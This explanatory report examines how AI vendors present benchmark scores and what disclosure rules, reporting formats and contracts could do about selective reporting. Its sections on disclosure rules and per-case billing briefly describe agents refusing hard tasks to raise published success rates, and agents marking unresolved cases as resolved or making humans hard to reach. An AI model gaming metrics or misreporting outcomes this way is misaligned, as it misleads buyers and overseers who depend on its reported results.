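Shortly after that launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of its comparisons.

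Some of that gain may be real. The best of ten scores drawn from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the ten versions were identical, their scores would differ only through luck in the voting, which matters less as votes accumulate. A gain that large therefore probably requires versions that voters like to different degrees, although in experiments on the real leaderboard, the researchers found that submitting several versions could help even when the models were identical. A company that releases the winning version gives customers a better model, at least at pleasing voters. The published score misleads customers if the company releases a different version, as Meta did, or if they don't know that its competitors had fewer tries.

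The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, saying that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody else could use. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some of the study's figures for Google were wrong. If the policy was public, the practice was not really a secret, though few people read the policy.

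A third case involves a benchmark's funding. When OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024, it highlighted the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, that the two organisations had agreed to keep this quiet until the announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers would have trusted it less if they had known, and a one-sentence disclosure would have been enough to tell them.

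These cases show that large vendors have sometimes presented results selectively. But critics went looking for such cases, so the examples can't show how common the practice is. Measuring that requires a test that covers many models at once.

### A test that found no clear inflation

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, ran such a test. If labs train for the benchmarks they report, or report only the flattering ones, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers first needed a common scale, because few models have taken the same tests. They assumed that

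score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores gave every model and every benchmark a place on one scale, on which the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year.

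To look for inflation, they estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks that at least one lab had reported and once from ten that no lab had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. The two estimates were on separate scales and couldn't be compared directly, so they put one shared benchmark in both groups to align the scales, then repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the shared one.

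Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. The researchers then repeatedly sorted the benchmarks into two random groups to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Chance produced a gap at least as large in 22 percent of cases on average, ranging from 10 to 37 percent depending on the shared benchmark. The difference was therefore not statistically significant.

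This result deserves weight because it covers many models and labs, and the researchers chose the benchmarks by a rule instead of picking scandals. If labs had inflated their scores by a year's worth of progress, the test would very probably have shown it. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the authors, and Epoch AI also makes FrontierMath, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

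There are several things the test could not have found:

- **Moderate inflation.** With only 19 benchmarks, the gap would have had to be roughly twice as large, or about five months of progress, to stand out clearly from chance.
- **An equal boost for every model.** If all models gained the same amount on the reported benchmarks, the formula would treat those benchmarks as easier and leave the capabilities unchanged. Such a boost wouldn't mislead a buyer about which model is better, but it would about how good any of them is.
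- **Omissions by a single lab.** A benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight labs had ever published a score on it. A lab that left out its own bad result on a test its rivals reported would not have affected the comparison.
- **Flattering settings.** Epoch AI ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, so a lab's choice of harness or number of attempts in its own announcement had no effect on those scores.

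Selective presentation mostly consists of omissions and flattering settings, and the Llama 4 episode involved a variant that never went on sale. The null result is good evidence against heavy, uneven inflation of scores, but we can learn very little from it about whether vendors choose numbers that buyers will misread.

### Why vendors might report agent scores anyway

The simplest explanation for why older tests have disappeared is that they no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model well behind the leaders, scores 98.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but 11.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7 percent. The leading labs' models would almost certainly do very well on MATH-500, so a wish to hide weaknesses would not explain why the labs have stopped reporting it.

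An old test can still show whether a model has become worse at something. If training a model to work as an agent slightly damaged its recall of facts, a vendor that no longer published MMLU scores would never have to disclose the damage. That would be a hidden tradeoff in the full sense. Outsiders can check for it cheaply by running the old tests on new models. If scores hold steady near the top, saturation explains the omission. If they have fallen, the model has become worse in a way that buyers were not told about.

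Labs also drop tests because the tests are bad. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because its grading was unreliable. OpenAI gave two tasks as examples, and the researchers' AI auditor had independently flagged both. The auditor found major flaws in 25.7 percent of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, such as instructions that left out something the grader required.

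The auditor also makes mistakes. Of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2, 58 percent closely matched problems that the benchmark's maintainers had set out to fix. The maintainers' list was incomplete, though, and some of the other findings were also real flaws. The researchers also found that removing the flawed tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10 percent, so the flaws had mostly made models look worse than they were.

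Moving from simple tests to realistic work doesn't make scores more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found major flaws in 13 percent of mathematics tasks and 38 percent of tasks from professional work. Realistic tasks are harder to specify and grade, so even an honest vendor that uses them will publish scores that are harder to interpret.

The products have changed too. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 24 of the 30 agents came out or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. A company that sells an agent for fixing software would be hiding something if it published only the model's score on school mathematics. End-to-end scores also spare buyers from working out the overall chance of success from the chances for each step.

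But even end-to-end tests leave out part of what buyers want. In 24 of the 26 coding benchmarks that *SLR-Eval* found in release announcements, the task states what the software should do and the grader checks whether it does it. None of the benchmarks' public descriptions mentions tasks that require judging whether the request itself makes sense. *SLR-Eval* tests this by giving agents early design proposals from projects such as Linux and Python and comparing their criticisms with those of the projects' own experts. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at "max" effort, scored 0.447 out of 1. The test didn't exist when vendors made their announcements, so they could hardly have been hiding weak results on it. Still, an agent that does very well on Terminal-Bench may disappoint a customer who gives it a badly thought-out request.

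Losing the single-skill scores may also matter less than it seems. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests labeled "knowledge" and "reasoning" often ranked the models similarly, so publishing both gave buyers little more information than publishing one. Their models ranged from tiny to very large, which makes rankings agree more than they would among a few close competitors. Safety tests often ranked the models differently even when they had the same label. One widely reported measure of social bias tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. It is often the only bias score in a commercial release, and a vendor could improve it by making its model better at reasoning without making it any fairer.

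A gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction can develop without anyone intending it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did. The simulated companies learned which investments raised their scores and moved away from what customers needed, although none had a strategy of gaming the tests. The researchers built that mismatch into the simulation and present its results only as hypotheses. Still, customers' disappointment does not prove a vendor's motives.

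### What would tell shrouding apart

All of these explanations predict more agent scores, so counting those scores will never distinguish them from shrouding. Examining the scores that vendors left out could do so. Outside testers have already run many models on tests that the models' makers chose not to report. A researcher could use Ho and colleagues' formula to predict each of those scores from the model's general capability, then check whether the model did better or worse than predicted.

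Suppose a lab's models scored three points higher than predicted on the tests it reported and three points lower on the tests it left out. If its competitors reported the omitted tests, saturation would be a poor explanation for leaving them out. The formula already shows such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The GeoBench results can't count against Anthropic, though, because none of the eight labs reported that test.

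The researcher would have to list the eligible tests in advance and search every document the lab had published, so that a score reported only in a system card wasn't counted as missing. A lab might also have good reason to skip tests of things its customers don't need. An omission would be suspicious if the lab had reported its score on that test when it was ahead and stopped after falling behind, while its competitors kept reporting theirs.

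Changes in the notes would also help show why a vendor switched to agent scores. Cost, time, the number of attempts and the spread between runs matter more for agents than for models that answer a single question. A vendor that switched only because its products had changed would have good reason to publish more of these details, which it often already has, while one that benefited from buyers' confusion would publish fewer. Nobody seems to have tracked this from one release to the next, although most of the old announcements and system cards are still online.

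## Would disclosure rules help?

If vendors don't publish their settings, costs and repeated results voluntarily, a government could require them to. Governments have already forced restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes and lenders to disclose things that buyers overlooked, and economists have measured the effects. Some of these rules changed what people bought, some changed very little, and one probably harmed the sickest patients.

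### A grade in the window

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grade on a card in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

Jin and Leslie studied the change in their 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They combined every inspection from 1996 to 1998 with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions across California. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

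Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to show it, and their hygiene improved almost as much. This fits the unravelling argument, since customers who know every restaurant has a card can treat a missing one as a bad grade. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners may simply have expected displaying the cards to become compulsory.

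The fall in illness made the study famous, but it turned out to be the weakest finding. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the hospital records from five years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

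Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it wouldn't explain a decline that began four years before the cards were introduced.

This reopens the question of whether inspectors gave more generous scores once an owner's income depended on the grade. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene really had improved. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, cites some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and research that found grade inflation in San Diego. The finding about revenue isn't affected, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it. Customers seem to have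 used the cards, but how much cleaner the kitchens became is uncertain.

Where a grade appears also affects how customers respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in which Yelp, the review site, posted San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 percent relative to the others. Adding an alert to the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one.

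### Choosing patients and neglecting what nobody measures

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Death rates among elderly bypass patients then fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, which looked like a success.

Economists who examined the Medicare records of nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients reached a different conclusion. They included patients who did not have surgery, because hospitals choose whom to operate on and a study of surgery patients alone would reflect those choices. In the two states, surgeons operated on more patients, but all of the increase was among healthier ones. Sicker patients were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, on a base of 9.4 percent. Costs also rose. The data covered at most the first four years of the policy, so the economists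 did not rule out long-run benefits.

AI agents can also be selective about which tasks they attempt. If a rule made vendors publish the success rate on tasks their agents attempt, a vendor could raise the rate by making its agent refuse difficult jobs. Counting refusals as failures, as Vals AI did in one version of its Fable 5 scores, prevents this, just as counting every heart attack patient did. The rate required by a rule would have to cover every task a tester submits.

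Nursing homes shifted their efforts when a federal program began publishing selected measures of their quality, first in six pilot states in April 2002 and then nationwide that November. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones.

A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, covers 5,434 homes. In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, one of the reported measures, fell by about a fifth. But inspectors, who check roughly 190 aspects of a home, issued about 1.2 more citations per inspection, mainly in areas such as quality of life and administration. Citations for unreported aspects of medical care barely changed, perhaps because some of the work that improved the reported measures also improved that care.

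Nonprofit homes reacted much as commercial ones did, so this kind of shift doesn't require a profit motive. Lu also cautions against assuming that residents were worse off overall. If the program covered what mattered most, focusing on it may have been a sensible use of limited staff. Other researchers found that the program had little general effect on quality or on families' choices, though homes with more competitors improved more.

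A disclosure rule had created what TerraChoice called a hidden tradeoff in the homes. A rule that made AI vendors publish only cost per task could create one too, because an agent that gives up early costs less to run. The rule would also have to require vendors to publish the success rate for the same tasks and settings beside the cost.

The nursing homes also supplied much of the published data. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, checked the homes' reports against hospital records for 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported only 60 percent of 98,669 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, and 68 percent of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers. Homes that reported fewer than half of their falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality, while those that reported more than 80 percent averaged 3.52.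 State inspectors rated the first group lower, at 2.69 stars against 2.84. The self-reported measures would have steered a family slightly towards homes that reported fewer of their falls.

### Showing a charge and limiting it

StubHub, a ticket resale site, showed everyone the full price on the first page until the autumn of 2015. It then ran an experiment on several million users, showing some of them the fees only later in the purchase. The fees were about 15 percent of the ticket price. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, found that showing the fees upfront led people to buy fewer and lower-quality tickets. Users who didn't see the fees upfront spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase.

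This is unusually direct evidence that a company can profit from hiding a charge that every buyer eventually sees before paying. At least 28 percent of the difference in revenue arose because people who saw the full price upfront picked cheaper seats. An AI customer who learns the cost of a task only afterwards might similarly choose a larger model or a higher effort setting than the task needs. The extra revenue is also a reason a site might not show its fees voluntarily. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every site had to show them, because customers could then compare full prices across sites.

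The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 combined limits with disclosure, so the two can be compared. It restricted the fees American card issuers could charge consumers. It also made them state on the bill how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments.

In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues followed 160 million accounts and compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The fee limits cut the annual cost of borrowing by 1.6 percent of the average balance, and by more than 5.3 percent for people with poor credit scores, saving borrowers about $12 billion a year in total. The disclosure raised the share of account holders who paid the 36-month amount by half a percentage point, from 5.7 percent, but the researchers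 detected no change in overall payments.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, limiting hidden charges raises visible prices. If a regulator capped the $20 hotel add-ons in the earlier example at $12, competition would push the price of the $90 room up to $94. Myopic guests would save $4 and sophisticated guests would pay $4 more. But Agarwal and colleagues found no offsetting rise in interest charges and no reduction in lending. Card issuers had apparently been keeping the fee revenue as profit, which fits the models in which firms can't or don't use hidden revenue to lower visible prices.

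The case for limiting card fees does not extend to AI prices in general, because card fees fell most heavily on people with few alternatives, while a business can usually switch to another model or a lower effort setting. But governments could set some narrow limits like those in the CARD Act. They could bar vendors from charging for a request when the model uses up its output allowance on reasoning and returns no answer, or require vendors to let customers set a maximum cost per job. These limits would work even for customers who never read the price page, though they could raise the token price slightly, since the vendor would still have to pay for the computing.

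### What a rule for AI would need

No experiment has varied the features of a disclosure rule one at a time across these markets, so any account of why some worked is partly guesswork. Buyers reacted when they saw an easily comparable figure while they were choosing, such as a card in a restaurant window or the full price on StubHub's first page. Credit card customers saw their figure on the bill, after they had spent the money, and many didn't act on it, though some may have understood it and lacked the cash.

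The source of the figure also mattered. Restaurant inspectors worked for the county and chose the day of the visit. Nursing homes reported their own falls, and surgeons could influence their death rates by choosing their patients. Even a simple, prominent measure can do harm if sellers can easily improve it without improving the product.

Cost per task is probably the closest AI equivalent of a restaurant hygiene grade. It is a single number that an outsider can check by running the tasks and paying the bill. Artificial Analysis already does this, but customers have to visit its website to see the results. To work like a grade in a restaurant window, the number would have to appear on the vendor's price page or in the menu where a developer selects a model and an effort setting.

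Reliability is harder to express as a letter grade, because different uses call for different measures and a single grade would mislead some buyers. But one line stating how many tasks an agent solved every time, sometimes and never would be useful to many buyers.

### What current rules require

Most of the main American and European rules that bear on AI claims are about deception or safety, and none was written to help buyers compare agents. The table shows whether each rule would require a vendor to publish the four facts that buyers most often lack.

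| Rule | Configuration | Results of repeated runs | Fallback rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rules on advertising claims | Only if leaving it out would mislead | Only if leaving them out would mislead | Only if leaving it out would mislead | Only if leaving it out would mislead |
| FTC fee rule | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly | No | Not explicitly | No |
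| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partly | Only if the chosen accuracy metric covers them | Perhaps, if it affects accuracy | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 percent accuracy when independent testing found 53 percent on general writing. According to the FTC, the company had built the tool to classify academic writing but told customers it had developed it using a much wider range of material. The final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making claims about its products' effectiveness without reliable evidence.

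Workado's claim resembles a benchmark score that holds for only one kind of work. But the claim was false for the use Workado advertised, while most of the scores discussed here are true and come with a note. Companies must also have evidence for their claims, but they don't have to publish it. OpenAI can therefore promise businesses a "lower cost per task" without releasing the data it needs to support that promise.

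An omission can also count as deception if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. The FTC judges advertising aimed at professionals by how those professionals would understand it, so it might expect an engineer to notice "within four attempts" or a different model's name printed under a score. Meta's promotion of Llama 4 with a rating from an unreleased version looks more vulnerable to a deception claim. For the subtler cases, the FTC would need evidence that buyers misread the claims, and no published experiment provides it.

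The FTC's 2026 inquiries into AI companies don't add a general duty to disclose. An inquiry can lead to an order against one company, as in the Workado case, and other companies may then become more careful. But an inquiry doesn't give buyers a common set of figures to compare.

The FTC's rule on hidden fees, in force since May 2025, comes closest to what StubHub's customers needed. It requires sellers who show a price to show the total, including mandatory fees. It covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging such as hotels, though the FTC originally proposed a rule for the whole economy. Even that version would have worked poorly for AI, because nobody can quote the total price of a job in advance. A rule for usage-based products would have to require sellers to disclose typical costs instead.

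The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing buyers. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. The required list includes intended tasks, input and output formats, technical requirements for integration and information about training data. It doesn't include benchmark scores or the number of attempts behind them. The Act also doesn't explicitly require providers to disclose how often a weaker model answers in place of the one offered, though a regulator might argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing this. Providers of the most powerful models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, but these concern large-scale risks, and the Act requires companies to document the results for regulators, not for customers.

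The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, go further. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, name the metric, and describe known circumstances that could affect it. They must also design the system to perform consistently. A recruitment company might therefore have to find out how its supplier's model behaves at a given effort setting or after a fallback. However, these duties fall on the company that provides the recruitment system, and they would not cover a typical coding or customer service agent. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, for these uses until as late as December 2027. Buyers will need to check which date applies.

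California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish basic facts about each new one, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of them. The law defines these risks by outcomes like more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an agent would cause by mishandling a third of its refunds.

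Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these safety rules also mainly cover large models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Those thresholds make sense for catastrophic risk but less sense for protecting buyers, who can misjudge a small model's reliability as easily as a large one's.

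### Two proposed reporting formats

Researchers have proposed formats that could fill some of these gaps. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers about the reporting of AI evaluations and presents a short summary card, separate from Reuel and colleagues' similarly named *Evaluation Cards*. The card lists the languages and types of input tested. For each capability, it gives the benchmark, the score, the metric and how testers prompted the model.

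The card may be most useful for showing what information is missing. When Dhar and colleagues filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could not identify the metric for 6 of its 11 benchmark results and had no safety results to enter. A standard form makes such gaps visible even to a myopic buyer. That could help unravelling work, much as the grade cards did in the Los Angeles cities where displaying them was optional.

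Dhar and colleagues want developers to link to the cards wherever people get the model, including the documentation and dashboards that API customers use. That would make the information available when people are choosing a model. They also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims and to name the team responsible for answering those challenges.

The current card is a poor guide to buying an agent, though, because it has no dedicated place for the effort setting, harness, fallback rate, cost or variation between runs. One of the example cards gives "Pass@1" as a metric, so the number of attempts can sometimes be included. Developers fill in the scores themselves, as nursing homes did. There is a section for outside assessments, but it covers risks, and it was blank on the cards for Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, another small open model.

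The other proposal, from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), is that testers should release the result for every question or task along with the overall score. Each record would contain the task, the exact input, the model's configuration, its response and the score. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

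Records like these would expose several of the problems described earlier. If a tester ran each task several times, readers could count how many tasks the agent solved every time. They could also see which tasks a developer had dropped, which answers came from a fallback model, and whether a weak category was hidden by an average. Producing the data takes little extra work, because every benchmark run already generates it and testers usually discard it after calculating the score. A vendor that has the records and withholds them comes close to shrouding, at least when no legal or ethical reason prevents their release.

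Almost no buyer would read 10 million responses. Regulators had the same problem with nursing homes. Inspectors' citations were public before 2002, but families struggled to compare them, so the government chose a few simple measures, and the homes neglected whatever those measures left out. More people will read a short card, but companies will be tempted to game it. Gaming is easier to detect in a full release, but only an expert can interpret one.

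The two formats would therefore work better together. Buyers would use the card, and independent testers would use the records to check it and to look for declines in areas the card doesn't cover. Testers would need the time and money to do this. Item-level records also don't protect against a vendor that invents or omits results, so someone would still have to rerun a sample of the tasks.

Customer demand may not be enough to bring such formats into general use. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. All but two had a card, but millions of downloads evidently hadn't led developers to adopt a common standard. A model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how thoroughly its card covered safety and related topics, while the developer's identity predicted thoroughness much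 better. The researchers measured thoroughness by counting keywords. The models were also free to download, and paying business customers may have more influence.

A narrow rule seems more promising than a long one. It could require any vendor that advertises a score to state beside it, in a standard form, the configuration, the average cost, the share of tasks that another model answered, and the results of repeated runs. Evidence from other markets suggests that some buyers would use this information, but how much it would improve their choices is unknown. The benefits would probably go mainly to smaller customers, who can't afford to run their own tests.

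### Cost, gaming, secrecy and change

Repeated runs cost money. Thinkingbox ran 507 tasks 20 times each. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort. At that rate, a test the size of Thinkingbox would cost about $269,000, though this is only a rough estimate because the two tests use different tasks. Five runs per task would cost about $67,000, and lower effort would usually cost less. These sums would be trivial for a leading lab but might matter to a start-up with a single agent. A rule could exempt small vendors or let them use fewer tasks, as long as they disclosed this on the form. It could also apply only to scores that vendors choose to advertise. Vendors could then control the cost, but some might advertise no scores at all.

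Gaming is a more serious objection, because vendors can train their models for whatever a rule measures. Publishing the tasks makes this easier, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts that contamination, the leak of test material into training data, is a concern. As a compromise, testers could publish the result for every task but keep some tasks secret until they replace them. They could also buy access as ordinary customers, so that a vendor couldn't easily give them better service. These measures would cost more and make results harder for outsiders to check, since they couldn't judge the quality of the secret tasks.

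Companies may also object that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the text of a model's reasoning, but a much weaker one for hiding the average cost of a public benchmark task, which any customer can measure. Fallback rates are somewhere in between. A very detailed breakdown might help someone get around the safeguards. But a biology company could learn a great deal from rates for broad fields such as biology or cybersecurity, and most attackers would learn little from them that they couldn't learn by trying.

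The hardest objection to answer is that AI products change too quickly. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year. Inspectors on that schedule could easily have missed the drop in Fable 5's software score after Anthropic changed its safeguards, since a successor was on sale by September.

A rule could require each figure to carry a date and an exact version, and require a new test when a vendor changes the model, its default effort or its safeguards. If every small update triggered a full test, vendors might delay useful fixes, including security fixes. A smaller weekly test on a random sample of tasks would be cheaper and would catch large declines. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 60 percent, the standard error is roughly 5 points, so a 20-point drop would usually stand out within a week, but a 3-point drop could go unnoticed for months.

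## How can an organisation find out what it is buying?

Hundreds of companies that sell AI to American state and local governments have filled in a standard form called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open questions cover topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies formed in 2023, wrote the form to help governments question vendors before buying, and more than 300 public organisations use it. Until disclosure rules improve, the easiest step for a buyer is to send vendors questions in writing.

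### What vendors answer when a buyer asks

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed for public agencies, using a three-point scale for how much the vendors disclosed. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at describing what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data. The form also asks for current performance, but 21 vendors gave no results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some of the others gave a number without saying what they had tested, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used a public dataset.

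These agencies asked about the missing attribute, which myopic buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model never think to do, but more than half of the vendors still didn't give them a figure. Under the unravelling argument, the agencies should now assume the worst about those vendors. It isn't clear that they do, because the coalition reviews the forms mainly for completeness, and people on both sides told the researchers that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

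The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, which helps explain why the answers tend towards business language. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its form. Another answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which matters to a buyer but doesn't measure how many of the reports contained mistakes. Vendors also worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws. Some buyers prefer the business answer too. A finance specialist at a small city said they cared only about how the product solves the problem, not about the programming.

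Many vendors also build on a model from another company, such as OpenAI, and can't see its training data or internal workings. Kuehnert and colleagues describe these vendors as unable, rather than unwilling, to answer some questions. They have a good excuse for leaving questions about training data blank, but a poor one for leaving questions about performance blank, since they can test their own products without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

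The researchers interviewed only vendors with 200 employees or fewer, so larger ones may answer differently. They could also judge only what vendors wrote, and a vendor that left out its results may never have run a test.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to treat the form as the start of a conversation, and to add pilots or independent audits. If a vendor claims "90% response accuracy", an agency can ask which tasks the vendor used, how many there were, what settings the model ran with and who decided whether an answer was right. A vendor that has run the test should be able to answer these questions in an email.

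### What the contract promises

Two leading vendors promise very little in their standard terms about whether the product works, so those terms do little to fill the gaps. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | No warranty of uninterrupted use | Service must broadly match its documentation; the warranty contains no uptime figure |
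| Accuracy of answers | No warranty; the customer must evaluate them | No warranty; the customer must evaluate them |
| Changes to the model | No specific clause in the main terms | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality, and a right to leave |
| Changes to prices | Within 30 days of posting | 14 days after posting |
| Publishing test results | No specific clause in the main terms | Public statements about the business relationship need permission |
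| Limit on most claims | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months |

According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI replaced this version with one that took effect in January 2026, so a buyer should check the current wording. Anthropic's main terms also incorporate other documents, including separate terms for particular services.

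The right to leave after a bad update is limited. The customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide, and then has to give 30 days' notice. If the customer ends the agreement other than for cause, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment is due immediately. The agreement doesn't specify whether leaving over an update counts as "for cause", so a customer with a large commitment should settle that before signing.

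OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, so customers have a claim if a documented feature stops working. But a benchmark score in a launch announcement probably doesn't count as documentation, and neither company guarantees that any particular answer will be correct.

Service level agreements cover whether a service is available and fast, not whether an agent does its work correctly. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets targets for uptime and speed, and an agent could meet both while wrongly refunding a third of all orders. For certain customers who reserve capacity in advance, Google aims to meet its speed target 99 percent of the time each month, and gives financial credits if it falls short.

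The standard terms for agents leave most of the risk with the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for what its Dots and other agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising those agents in a way that suits the task.

Customers should check a supplier's terms before publishing what they find. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, compared eleven AI systems and reviewed each company's public terms before naming it. They found no explicit ban on publishing aggregate comparisons in OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. But one company that hosts open-weight models prohibited all benchmarking, and they withheld its name. Such a ban is closer to deliberate shrouding than simply omitting a number, because it also discourages others from supplying the number.

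A large customer can often negotiate better terms, and the most useful one to add is probably an acceptance test. The test would use a fixed set of the customer's own tasks, a stated configuration and a minimum success rate, with a refund if the product falls below that rate. A public index is a poor substitute because testers keep revising it.

### Paying for results

Some buyers may prefer to pay only when the agent succeeds, for example by paying a fixed price for each customer service case it resolves. Like the warranty in Grossman's model, this makes the vendor pay for failures, as well as for reasoning tokens and repeated turns. There seems to be little published evidence on how such contracts work out for buyers of AI, so the rest of this argument relies mostly on arithmetic.

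When a vendor charges per resolved case, the real cost depends largely on who decides which cases are resolved. Suppose the vendor charges $2 per resolved case and counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within three days. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI agent resolves 600 and passes 250 to the company's staff. In the other 150, the customer gives up or phones instead. The vendor bills for 750 cases, or $1,500, so each real resolution costs $2.50. If each of the 150 falsely resolved cases later costs the company $15 in staff time and lost business, that adds $2,250, more than the vendor's bill.

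The buyer therefore still carries the risk of mistakes that look like successes. The vendor has some reason to produce them, since an agent that makes it hard to reach a person will close more cases. The vendor can also protect its margin by using a cheaper model or putting less effort into each case, and it may be tempted to pass difficult cases to the buyer's staff, much as heart surgeons could choose healthier patients.

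Buyers can limit these problems by checking a random sample of the cases the vendor marked as resolved. If the company contacted 200 of the 750 customers and found that 40 still had their problem, it would estimate that 20 percent of the resolutions were false, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The contract could reduce the bill by that percentage. It should also state what share of all cases the agent must attempt.

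### How many test runs are enough?

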